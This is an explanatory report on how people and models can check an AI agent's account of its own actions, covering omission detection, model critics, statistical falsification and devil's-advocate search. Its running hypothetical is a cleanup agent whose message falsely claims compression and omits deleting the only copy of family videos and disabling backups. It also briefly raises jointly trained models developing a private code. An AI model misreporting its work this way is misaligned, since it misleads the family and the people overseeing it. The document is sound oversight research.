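Reconstruction has a problem similar to the one with alternatives and questions, because the result depends on how the tester measures the distance between the rebuilt state and the real one. In bytes, the missing videos are enormous and the backup setting is a single character, so whether backups are off would barely affect a score based on bytes. A strict comparison would instead fail a good description for leaving out the exact time at which the agent deleted each file, and only a description about as long as the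 full list of changes would pass. As with completeness, the tester has to choose which measurements count.

The hidden code can also arise here. If the describer and the rebuilder are models trained together, they can come to use ordinary words with private meanings, and the rebuilt state will match even though a person would misread the description. It is safer to use a rebuilder that had no part in the describer's training, or a person who follows the description literally.

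## Verification by people

A person who checks the agent's message against the family's computer has to judge whether each claim is true and notice any differences the message doesn't mention. A verdict such as "the message looks right" mixes the results of these two tasks. People are usually much better at judging claims than at noticing omissions, so testers should measure the two separately.

Omissions are harder to check than claims. A claim gives the checker a place to look, such as the temporary folder. The message doesn't mention the holiday videos, so the checker has to think of them unprompted or happen to open the place where they used to be. Checking the message's four claims takes four judgements, but a person searching 200,000 files for something the message left out has no clear point at which to stop.

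### Change blindness

When a picture changes in front of someone, the flash of movement draws the eye. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested how well people find changes without that flash. They made one large change to each of 48 colour photographs of real scenes by removing an object, moving it or changing its colour. The screen alternated between the original and the altered picture, showing each for 240 milliseconds at a time, with a blank grey field for 80 milliseconds in between. The ten observers in each experiment knew which types of change to expect. They pressed a key when they saw what was changing and then described it.

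Five other people had already written a short description of each scene. The researchers called an object central if at least three of the five mentioned it, and marginal if none did.

| Condition | Average time to find the change |
|---|---|
| Blanks, central object | 4.7 seconds |
| Blanks, marginal object | 10.9 seconds |
| No blanks | 0.9 seconds |

For some pictures, observers needed more than 50 seconds to find a change that was obvious once they had seen it. Marginal changes took longer to find even though they covered over 20% more area on average. Showing each picture for longer at a time made little difference. Someone who looks through a folder in the saved copy, closes it and then opens the same folder on the cleaned computer has a similar problem, because no movement shows what is missing.

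In another experiment, Rensink and colleagues showed observers one or two words before each trial. When the words named the part of the scene that was changing, observers found the change much faster. If the words were always right, the gap between central and marginal objects was no longer statistically significant. Words that named another part of the scene didn't help. Similarly, a claim in a description directs a person to the part it names, which helps them check that claim but doesn't help them find changes the description omits.

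These observers also had an advantage over most checkers, because they knew that each picture contained a change. A family reading the agent's message doesn't know whether anything is missing from it. The observers were also slowest to see changes in marginal objects, the ones other people hadn't thought to mention, so a checker may overlook the same differences as the writer of the description.

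People can look straight at something and not notice that it has changed. An experimenter with a map asked 15 pedestrians for directions on the Cornell University campus. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them, and one of the carriers changed places with the experimenter. The replacement wore different clothes and had a clearly different voice, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed. All seven were about the same age as the experimenters. When the experimenters dressed as construction workers, in clothes that still differed visibly from each other's, only 4 of 12 students in that age group noticed. One student who missed the switch explained that she had seen only a construction worker. A checker who opens the photo folder and registers only "photos" could similarly miss that half of them are gone.

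Checking text against text is hard too. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise summaries of passages a few thousand words long. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to make hard to detect. The checkers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to find everything, but they found the planted flaw only 27% of the time. That figure covers hard-to-detect flaws in general, so the rate for omissions alone could be higher or lower.

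### Errors in judging claims

Even when they know where to look, two careful people can disagree about whether a claim is true. Suppose the agent removed some photographs taken a second apart and reported "duplicate photos gone". A system administrator who takes "duplicate" to mean an identical file would call the claim false, while a parent who only wants one picture of each moment might call it true. Zhong and colleagues remarked in 2022 that everyone agrees on what the number 7 means, but there is no standard way to interpret a claim in ordinary language. They cite research in which annotators from different social backgrounds disagreed about which sentences were offensive. Testers can reduce these disagreements by writing down in advance what counts as a duplicate, but the family still needs to know which definition the testers used.

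Some claims take expertise to check, even when they are short and clear. Judging whether "The deleted files were safe to remove" is true requires knowing which programs still used those files. In the D5 study, Zhong and colleagues say it takes medical training to decide reliably whether a patient's account of a drug experience mentions psychedelics.

Checkers may not admit that they lack the knowledge to judge a description. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers with a median of five years' Python experience to review code written by ChatGPT. The reviewers could decline any task but declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or wasn't in English. Yet the researchers could see that some reviewers didn't know the software libraries involved. A "can't tell" button is worth having, but it won't catch every case where a checker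 lacks the knowledge.

Checkers can also confirm a false claim because they expect it to be true. Zhong and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers who confirmed the D5 finding about women's happy moments may have associated women's activities with family, and so seen family where the text didn't mention it. Reading family into 8 more of every 100 accounts by women would have been enough to produce the description's validity score of 0.08.

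Someone who expects a cleanup tool to delete junk will readily believe that a deleted folder was junk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies of the shortcuts people take with AI output. Some users treat fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and often lead to the right conclusion, but they let the checker accept a claim without looking at the state.

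### Describing the states before reading the description

Most people would read the agent's message first and then look at the computer. This is quick and makes good use of the places the claims name, but it also suggests to the checker which parts of the computer matter and what to expect there. A slower protocol starts with the states:

1. The tester gives the checker both states without the description.
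2. The checker lists every difference they can find within a fixed time.
3. The tester takes a copy of the list, so that the checker can't revise it later, and hands over the description.
4. The checker looks up each claim in the states and marks it true, false or "can't tell".
5. The checker compares the two lists. Anything that is only on their own list is a possible omission.
6. Another person checks whether each possible omission is a real difference.

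Suppose a parent spends half an hour on step 2 and notices the extra free space and the missing videos. The message mentions the free space but not the videos, so it may have left them out. Neither the parent's list nor the message includes the change to the backups, so comparing the two can't reveal it.

Two papers give indirect reasons to expect this order to work better. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) mentions cognitive forcing functions, which slow people down so that they think more critically about an AI's output. Writing a list first serves the same purpose. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review that includes delaying the AI's answer among ways to counter people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Neither paper measures how many more omissions people find when they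 look at the states first.

The time needed is easier to predict. Judging four claims about a home computer might take ten minutes, while listing the differences between its two states by hand could take all afternoon. A tester with many messages to check could use the slower protocol on a random sample and check only the claims in the rest.

#### Hiding who wrote what

People tend to rate their own work generously. In part of the study by McAleese and colleagues, programmers added bugs to code, described each one, and then rated their descriptions alongside criticisms written by models. They typically gave their own descriptions higher ratings than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, nobody rated their own criticisms or knew who had written the ones they rated. Each rater saw four criticisms of the same code at once, because ratings are more consistent when raters compare criticisms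 directly.

When a test compares two agents' messages, the checker shouldn't know which agent wrote which. It may also help to hide which state came first. But hiding labels can't stop a checker from relying on a stereotype if the examples reveal the group. In the D5 study, for example, a judge could often have guessed from an account's content whether a woman had written it.

#### Voting on claims and pooling omissions

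Several people checking separately will make fewer errors than one. They can vote on each claim, but the tester should pool all the omissions they report, because it is enough for one person to notice the missing videos.

Suppose each checker judges a claim correctly 80% of the time and notices a given omission 27% of the time, the rate at which people found the planted flaws in summaries. If their errors are independent, the results are:

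| Checkers | Majority is right about a claim | At least one notices the omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 27% |
| 3 | 90% | 61% |
| 5 | 94% | 79% |

Requiring a majority of checkers to notice an omission would make the search worse. With three checkers, at least two would notice the omission only 18% of the time, which is less often than one checker alone. Pooling the checkers' reports also collects all their false alarms, so they should then vote on each reported omission, since by that stage they have a specific claim to check and know where to look.

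Checkers' errors are rarely independent in practice. If all five checkers share a stereotype or overlook settings, the real figures will be lower than those in the table. So adding an administrator to a group of parents probably helps more than adding another parent.

Disagreement over single items matters less when the tester only wants an average. Three of the D5 study's researchers rated 400 descriptions for relevance to a user's goal, without knowing which ones the model had written with the goal in its instructions. Zhong and colleagues report that agreement between the raters was only moderate, at 0.56 where 1 is perfect. Each rater still found that stating the goal made descriptions more relevant. The family can't average over hundreds of messages, so they need to settle a disagreement about one claim.

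### Measuring a catch rate

Measuring how well a checker notices omissions requires messages with known omissions. Suppose a tester plants 20 omissions, mixes the affected messages with others, and gives them all to a checker who doesn't know which are which. If the checker reports 12 of the 20, the catch rate is 60%.

This number has several uses. If the same checker also reports three real omissions, the best estimate is that there were 3 / 0.6 = 5 and that two remain. It also shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose half of all messages omit exactly one important difference and the rest omit none. A checker with a 60% catch rate who finds nothing (and never raises false alarms) leaves a chance of

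(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29

that the message still has an omission. That is better than 0.5, but few families would accept it for their only copy of a folder.

With only 20 trials, the 60% result is consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The average can also hide large differences between kinds of omission. If the checker caught 9 of 10 unmentioned folder deletions but only 3 of 10 unmentioned setting changes, the estimate for an unmentioned change to the backup settings would be 30%.

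The tester should also include some messages with nothing missing, because someone could catch all 20 planted omissions by claiming that every message omits a deleted folder, a changed setting and a missing program.

#### Planted and real omissions

The 60% catch rate carries over to real omissions only if they are as easy to notice as the planted ones. An easy way to plant an omission is to delete a sentence describing a difference from an existing message. But the writer had already noticed that difference, while real omissions are often differences the writer overlooked. If the checker tends to overlook the same things, the catch rate for real omissions will be lower. The tester can instead make another change to a copy of the cleaned computer and leave the message as it is, but then the result depends on the tester's choice of changes.

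McAleese and colleagues tried to make planted errors realistic. They paid programmers to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that a bug-finding model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers also trained other models to detect whether someone had tampered with code, to check whether the editing itself gave the bugs away. Small models did poorly at this, though larger ones did better.

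The planted bugs were still more serious on average than naturally occurring ones, and harder for people to find. But a human rater had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison, so it doesn't show that natural bugs in general are easy to find. Any collection of real omissions has the same bias, because someone has to notice an omission before adding it.

Two checkers can estimate how many omissions remain without planting any. For example, Anna reports 12 real omissions in a batch of messages and Ben reports 10, 8 of which are also on Anna's list. Ben therefore found two thirds of Anna's omissions. If he also found two thirds of all the omissions, there are 15 in total. Together they found 14, so about one remains. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The calculation assumes that an omission found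 by one person is no more likely to be found by the other. When both people find the obvious omissions and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

### Critiques written by models

A model can compare the description with the two states and list possible omissions. If it outputs "the message doesn't mention that the video folder is gone", the checker can verify that claim by looking for the folder, instead of having to notice unprompted that it is missing.

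Saunders and colleagues tested this with their summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. In the experiment, some checkers saw eight critiques written by a language model and could adopt, edit or ignore each one.

| Measured on misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
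|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Most of the model's critiques were about information missing from the summary, and this kind of criticism also increased the most. The share of criticisms that were invalid stayed about the same, but people made more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, checkers missed more than half of the planted flaws. The researchers also found signs that a model could often tell that a summary was flawed even when it couldn't say what was wrong. A lack of suggestions from a model critic is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

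McAleese and colleagues tried the same idea with GPT-4 and real programming questions. They trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors, using human ratings of its critiques. It found many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews. The model also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include both a real bug and a false one.

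Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted comments but less often added their own. The edited critiques had fewer false alarms than the model's but weren't more comprehensive. The reviewers improved the critiques mainly by judging claims, as one would expect if people find it harder to notice omissions.

In the same study, the researchers also tested CriticGPT outside programming, on answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second rater reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. A persuasive but mistaken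 critique may also have lowered some of the ratings.

### Over-reliance and stronger models

More recent experiments have tested whether people can tell when a model's help is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results on 122 items with low confidence scores, where human judgement is needed most. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance. When the AI's suggestion was right, 77% of participants adopted it, and when it was wrong, 61% did.

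*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that how much an AI fact-checker helps human raters depends on how its work is presented. Some presentations helped the most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain. Another raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and had no effect when it was wrong. The paper suggests that search results and evidence may still be useful to raters when the AI's conclusion is wrong. For state differences, the equivalent would be to show the file listings from before and after the cleanup alongside the critic's comment.

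Recchia and colleagues tested two simple forms of help and found no overall advantage from either. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right about 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In another study, people researched the model's answers online, and some also received guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

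These studies used questions with a right answer, so they measure how well people judge claims. They don't show how many omissions people would find in a description, but they do suggest that people can be confident in their checking without being careful.

A stronger model should find more real omissions when it critiques a description, but people may also find its mistakes harder to reject. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments in which a model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The stronger the model, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. Part of that success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more. Any test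 of critique-assisted checking should therefore compare it with simply accepting whatever the model says.

Some results pass that comparison. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were less accurate than the AI when both answered exam questions directly. When people criticised the AI's answers to a set of mathematics questions, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the AI's original answers. People who assessed critiques of the answers reached 56%. The AI was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model for its time, so the result is weak evidence about checking a model that makes rarer and subtler mistakes.

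The family has an advantage over people judging exam answers, because its members usually know what they had and can look at the computer. If a critic reports that the video folder is gone, anyone can open the disk and check. A checker can limit over-reliance on the critic by accepting a comment only after looking at the place it names. The critic's omissions are harder to guard against, because a family that has just confirmed five of its comments has good reason to trust it and little reason to look for a sixth problem. Someone should therefore list the differences they can find before seeing either the agent's message or the critic's comments.

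## Searching for counterexamples

A person or model searching for counterexamples starts from the description and tries to find or construct a case in which it fails, whereas someone who lists the differences between two states notices whatever stands out. A counterexample to faithfulness is a case in which one of the description's claims is false. A counterexample to completeness is a pair of states that fit the description equally well but that the person would value differently.

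Searching also differs from asking random questions. After n right answers to random questions, a tester can put an upper limit of about 3/n on the reader's error rate, but could need hundreds of thousands of questions to reach the family's backup setting. A searcher who knows that cleanup tools sometimes interfere with backups can check that setting first, but can't set such a limit, because hand-picked cases don't represent the rest. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates the two tasks. Falsification is the search for one disturbance that makes a system violate a safety requirement, while acceptance and certification require an estimate of how probable failure is.

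*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often undirected testing finds a counterexample. The experiment used 403 programming-competition problems, each with a wrong solution that someone had submitted. A language model that was given only the problem wrote a program to generate random inputs, which exposed 58 of the wrong solutions (14%) within a minute. To expose the others, a searcher would generally have to read the solution and work out where it goes wrong.

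### Contradicting a claim

To search for a counterexample to faithfulness, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Split the description into single claims.
2. For each claim, work out what else must be true of the two states if the claim is true.
3. Decide, before looking, what observation would contradict it.
4. Look for that observation in the places where it is most likely to turn up.

For the agent's message to the family, the search goes like this:

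| Claim | What it implies | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| More free space | The disk has more free bytes than the saved copy | It does |
| Duplicate photos gone | No two photos are identical | No identical pair |
| Temporary files gone | The temporary folder is empty | It is empty |
| Documents compressed | The documents take up less space than in the saved copy | They take up the same space |

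One observation is enough to show that the last claim is false. The other claims have survived very different amounts of searching. A single number settles the claim about free space, but the claim about duplicates covers every pair of photos, and 10,000 photos make about 50 million pairs. A program can compare them all, while a person would do better to look in folders of email attachments and phone uploads, where duplicates tend to collect.

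Mistakes usually come from step 2. The claim that a computer has more free space doesn't imply that it starts faster, so a slow start isn't evidence against the claim. The claim that an agent's cleanups usually turn off backups describes a tendency, so one computer with its backups on doesn't refute it. The reverse mistake is to treat a few striking examples as a pattern. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* when they distinguish failure cases from failure modes.

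### Claims that need several measurements

Suppose the agent had also claimed that the computer now starts faster. Start-up times vary from day to day, so the tester needs statistics and may want to run several tests. But a tester who keeps trying new tests until one gives a significant result will confirm many false claims.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER to limit this risk. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. What POPPER tries to refute, though, is the opposite of the claim, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Here that would be "the cleanup made no difference to speed". POPPER works in rounds:

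1. One agent derives a consequence of the null hypothesis, such as "average start-up times are the same", and designs a test of it. This agent sees how the data is organised but not the data itself, so it can't choose a test whose result it already knows.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, discards tests of anything that the null hypothesis doesn't imply.
3. A second agent runs the test and reports a p-value.
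4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the e-values from all the rounds together.

If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER counts the claim as validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a set maximum.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10, no matter how many bets they make or when they stop. With α = 0.1, POPPER should therefore validate at most 10% of false claims.

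One of the claims in the study was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein in the immune system. With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p. The first test gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which brought the product to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and took the product to 30.78, well past the threshold of 10. (That is half of what the three p-values give by themselves, as if the failed test had counted as p = 1.)

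Huang and colleagues made false claims for their experiments by shuffling the columns of the datasets, which destroys any relationship in them. These are the ranges across three sets of claims:

| Method | False claims validated | True claims validated |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8–10% | 58–64% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13–34% | 61–90% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 17–31% | 65–80% |
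| A model that writes and revises its own analysis | 7–12% | 7–48% |

Nine human experts had error rates similar to POPPER's on one of these sets but took almost ten times as long. The study was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy. Shuffling is also a fairly easy test of error control because it removes the correlations in the data. In practice, a false claim often names something that only correlates with the real factor.

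The word "falsification" can be confusing here, because a claim that POPPER fails to validate hasn't been refuted. POPPER failed to validate around four in ten of the true claims. To refute "the computer starts faster", a tester has to use the claim itself as the null hypothesis, and the claim has to say how much faster. Slow starts can refute "at least five seconds faster", but "faster" alone could always mean a hundredth of a second.

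#### Invalid p-values

The 10% limit holds only if the p-values are valid and each test follows from the null hypothesis. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false claims in one set. In an analysis of POPPER's failures, 36% came from misinterpreted p-values and 17% from tests that did not follow from the null hypothesis.

Newer models still make such errors. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, gave agents 425 tasks based on real research data. The agent received a question and a dataset, chose a statistical test, and reported a p-value and a yes-or-no conclusion. GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 93% of the easier tasks and 58% of the harder ones, where random guessing would get 50%. On the harder tasks, it reached the right conclusion with a p-value close to the reference in only 31% of attempts. One agent noticed extreme values in the data,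 used a method sensitive to them anyway, and reported a relationship that wasn't there. A p-value that differs from the reference isn't always wrong, since several analyses may be defensible, but wrong conclusions on 42% of the harder tasks are too many for a system whose guarantee assumes valid tests.

#### Many claims at once

POPPER limits the risk of error for a single claim. If a tester checks a long list of claims, some false ones can still pass by chance. The D5 study faced the same problem. Madras and colleagues had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as when an image generator draws cats of a certain colour. Without statistical testing, between 40% and nearly 100% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

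Their remedy is an e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the e-values of K claims from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kα), and accepts the first k claims. With ten claims and α = 0.1, a claim needs an e-value of 100 to pass alone, but five claims can pass together with 20 each. Unlike the original procedure, this one is valid however the tests depend on each other, so it suits claims about overlapping changes on one computer. It reduced the share of false patterns to roughly the 10% target, but also removed 36% of the true ones on average. The researchers' own method, DISCO, adjusts K to the number of claims tested and found more true patterns than comparable methods under the same limit.

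### Two after-states that fit the same description

Even if every claim passes, the family still doesn't know about the videos. The search for a counterexample to completeness asks what else could be the case, given that everything in the description is true:

1. Start with a faithful description.
2. Generate several after-states in which every claim in the description is true.
3. Ask the person how much they prefer each one to the baseline.
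4. If two of the values are clearly different, identify what distinguishes the two after-states, look it up in the real one, and add the answer to the description.
5. Repeat until the searcher can find no such pair within the time available.

The claim about compression has to be removed first, because the real after-state doesn't fit a description that contains it. Suppose that, in this family, values more than 2 apart count as clearly different.

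| Description so far | Two after-states that fit it | Values | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gains | Videos still there; videos gone | +5 and −5 | The only copy of the videos is gone |
| Three gains, videos gone | Backups on; backups off | −5 and −10 | Backups are off |
| Three gains, videos gone, backups off | Old desktop picture; new desktop picture | −10 and −10 | Nothing |

The searcher needs to know in advance only that the agent could have deleted the videos, not that it did. The family's answers show that it is worth checking whether the videos were deleted, and then someone looks in the folder. Because the family judges each after-state as a whole, its answers can also reflect interactions, such as duplicate photos being worth more as spares when backups are off.

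A search that covered every possible after-state and found no counterexample would prove the description value-complete. Let S be the set of after-states that fit a faithful description s, and suppose no two of them differ in value by more than ε. The real after-state is in S, so its value V* lies between the lowest and highest values in S. A reader who knows only s will give a value V(s) in the same range. That range is no wider than ε, so |V(s) − V*| ≤ ε.

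The converse doesn't hold. In the earlier table of possible messages, "videos gone" gave the family the right total because the other changes happened to cancel out. The search would reject that message, since after-states with backups on and off both fit it and are 5 apart. The search is stricter than value-completeness here, so the family learns that its backups need attention.

Its weakness is that it has no natural end. In the next round, the searcher could propose an after-state in which the tax records are gone too. The description doesn't exclude this state, and the family would value it much less. The tester checks, finds the tax records in place, and adds "the tax records are still there". The same could happen with the address book, the children's homework and everything else the family cares about. A broader claim, such as "no other personal files are missing", excludes all of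 these after-states. But like "nothing else changed", it needs an exhaustive comparison to support it.

### Armstrong's devil's advocate

The devil's advocate that Armstrong proposed in 2017 is a search for this second kind of counterexample. He gives it a proposed world w′ and the model's description of how w′ differs from the actual world w, in the form of a list of variables with their labels and values. The advocate has to produce a statement s that meets three conditions:

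1. It is accurate. In Armstrong's notation, A(h, s, w, w′) is true, so the person h would also understand it.
2. The model doesn't already capture it. The model's description together with s is more accurate than the description alone.
3. The person agrees that s is an important fact.

Other AIs may defend w′, and the two sides can reply to each other before the person decides whether s is important. Everyone may use only accurate descriptions. If the advocate loses, Armstrong counts w′ as well described by the model.

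For the family, the advocate might say, "The only copy of the holiday videos is gone," and argue that this is true, that the agent's message omits it, and that the family cares about it. A defender could answer that the grandmother has the same videos on a disc. If so, the advocate's statement was inaccurate, but the search still produced a useful fact. Or the defender might point out that the folder held only clips the family had marked for deletion, in which case the loss would be real but unimportant.

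A winning statement yields a counterexample to completeness, which consists of two after-states that fit the same description. One is the real after-state, and in the other the videos are still in place. The advocate only has to find true statements about the real after-state, so it needs access to that state or a good model of it, whereas the procedure above can begin from guesses.

Armstrong also considers requiring the person to agree that s is important and negative, which would suit someone mainly concerned with hidden harm. But if the agent had also rescued files from a failing part of the disk, an advocate restricted to bad news wouldn't mention that, and the family might undo a cleanup it would have wanted to keep.

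### Elicitors

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed a similar kind of search in 2022. (davidad is the online name of the researcher David Dalrymple.) In his plan, people and AI systems build a formal model of the world and write down what they want in the model's language. An AI then looks for a strategy that provably satisfies those wishes within the model.

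AI services called elicitors help people to express their wishes formally. Some of them generate trajectories (possible courses of events) that satisfy all the current wishes but that people would strongly disapprove of. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, compare this to red-teaming, where testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses. If the family had asked for more free space without losing any photos, an elicitor might propose a trajectory in which an agent moves all the photos to a public website. This would satisfy both wishes and show the family that it also has to mention privacy.

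The plan includes a corresponding test for the model of the world, in which other AI services generate trajectories that the model allows but that people would find very surprising as descriptions of what could happen. The plan separates factual mistakes from gaps in what people have asked for, much as a tester separates false claims from omissions.

These are design ideas, and the draft reports no experiments testing them. In March 2024, davidad added a note that the draft was largely outdated and that his programme thesis had replaced it. That thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), launched a programme at the British research funder ARIA. He used to direct the programme and now advises it.

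### What an unsuccessful search shows

Armstrong's rule that w′ is well described if the advocate loses depends on how good the advocate is. Let c be the searcher's catch rate for counterexamples, and suppose again that there are no false alarms. After a failed search,

odds that a counterexample exists = previous odds × (1 − c).

A failed search lowers a 50% probability of a counterexample to 9% if c = 0.9, but only to 48% if c = 0.09.

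The second figure is realistic for some searchers. Sinha and colleagues removed the wrong solutions that random inputs had exposed, along with 21 that contained deliberate traps, and asked five models to find inputs that made the remaining 324 fail. The best model, o3-mini, succeeded with about 9% of them, although, judging by its competition rating, it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Giving it the correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Still, the gap between solving and refuting is a reason to measure c instead of inferring it from a model's general ability.

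Training can raise c. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates training problems by taking theorems of the form "if H₁ and H₂, then C" and deleting H₁. If the theorem needs H₁, the shortened version is false, and any counterexample to it must be a case where H₁ fails. This method produced about 575,000 candidate problems. The trained model's single-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than that of the strongest model it was compared with.

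The same method could produce practice problems for descriptions. The tester would delete one claim from a thorough description of a cleanup and ask the searcher for two after-states that fit the remaining claims but differ in value. If the full description had no counterexamples, at least one of them must make the deleted claim false, so the tester can check the answer easily. Li and colleagues caution that deleting a condition the theorem never needed creates no counterexample. Similarly, deleting "the desktop picture is new" gives the searcher nothing to find. The success rate on these problems is only an estimate of c for real omissions, which may be harder to think of.

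### Flooding the reader with trivial facts

An advocate can easily meet Armstrong's first two conditions thousands of times. Every file on the disk has a last-opened date, and each new date is an accurate fact that the agent's message doesn't contain. The third condition rules out these facts only after the family has read them, and by then the family may have stopped paying attention. Statistical error control doesn't help, because it removes false statements and these are true. Madras and colleagues leave for future work the question of which findings are interesting.

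One solution is to penalize rejected statements. Suppose the advocate gains 9 points for each statement that the family accepts as important and loses 1 point for each that it rejects. Submitting a statement then raises the advocate's expected score only if the chance of acceptance, p, satisfies 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. This already gives the advocate no reason to mention an obscure setting with a one in twenty chance of being serious, and a larger penalty would discourage more warnings along with the trivia. The points should therefore depend on how much a statement changes the family's valuation, so that a small chance of a large loss is still worth reporting.

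The advocate can also combine similar facts. For example, the family can judge the single statement "The cleanup changed the last-opened date of every file" instead of 200,000 separate ones. Limiting the number of statements per round has a similar effect, since it forces the advocate to put the most important ones first.

### Shared blind spots

If the model that wrote the message did not account for backups, a second copy may not either. If a counterexample is initially as likely as not, one failed search with c = 0.6 leaves a 29% chance that one exists, as it did for the human checker. A second failed search lowers this to 14% if the two searchers' misses are independent, but leaves it at 29% if they always miss the same things.

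Models seem to rely on prior assumptions about where to look. In the experiments by Madras and colleagues, the methods with statistical guarantees had the most trouble finding the conditions under which image generators draw accurate mirror images. The researchers suggest that the models' assumptions about likely patterns were less useful in such an unusual domain.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that a falsification method often keeps finding the same failure, for example the likeliest or the worst one, and leaves the others unexplored. The completeness procedure avoids part of this problem. Once "the videos are gone" is in the description, every after-state in the next round must match it, so the searcher can't use the videos for another counterexample.

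The obvious remedy for shared blind spots is to use different searchers. They can be models from different developers, or one searcher can work from the list of changed files without seeing the agent's message. Disagreement between models can also show where to look. *Mind the Gap* (2026) summarises experiments on models trained to follow the same written rules. When the models behaved very differently in scenarios that forced a choice between values, the rules often had contradictions or gaps. A tester could give several models the agent's message and ask each one to describe the computer's current state. If one assumes that the backups are running and another doesn't, the message is unclear about the backups.

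Models can also disagree about whether something fits a text at all, which matters for step 2 of the completeness procedure. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. One flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, and the other two flagged about 36% each. Most of the disagreements the researchers examined came from different readings of the rules rather than carelessness. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar data may all have learned the same assumption.

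### Recognising a counterexample

In programming and mathematics, software can confirm a counterexample. Sinha and colleagues ran the wrong solution alongside a correct one, and Li and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. For descriptions, software can often confirm that an after-state fits the description, but only the person can confirm that two after-states differ in value. A searcher that finds the right pair still fails if the family sees no difference that matters between them.

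The searcher can make the comparison easier by showing the family only the differences between the two after-states, since comparing two whole disks would involve all the difficulties described in the previous section. It can also state the consequences, because a family that may not care that "backups are off" probably will care that "if this disk fails, you will lose everything you add from today." But dramatic wording can make a small difference seem large, so a defender, or someone else with access to the computer, should be able to challenge the stated consequences.

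The family's answers will also vary for reasons unrelated to the computer. To measure this variation, the tester can occasionally show the same after-state twice. If the family's two values for it are often 3 apart, a gap of 3 between different after-states means little, and the threshold has to be higher. The tester can also present the pairs in random order, without revealing which after-state is real, to keep the family from defending what has already happened.

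None of this helps with differences that the person couldn't recognise under any explanation. The family would give both after-states the same value in these cases, so even a perfect searcher would report finding nothing.

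## Omitted differences that people care about

An agent's message can pass every available test and still omit a difference that would have changed the family's mind. More testing of the same kind often doesn't help, because the testers miss the difference for the same reason the agent did.

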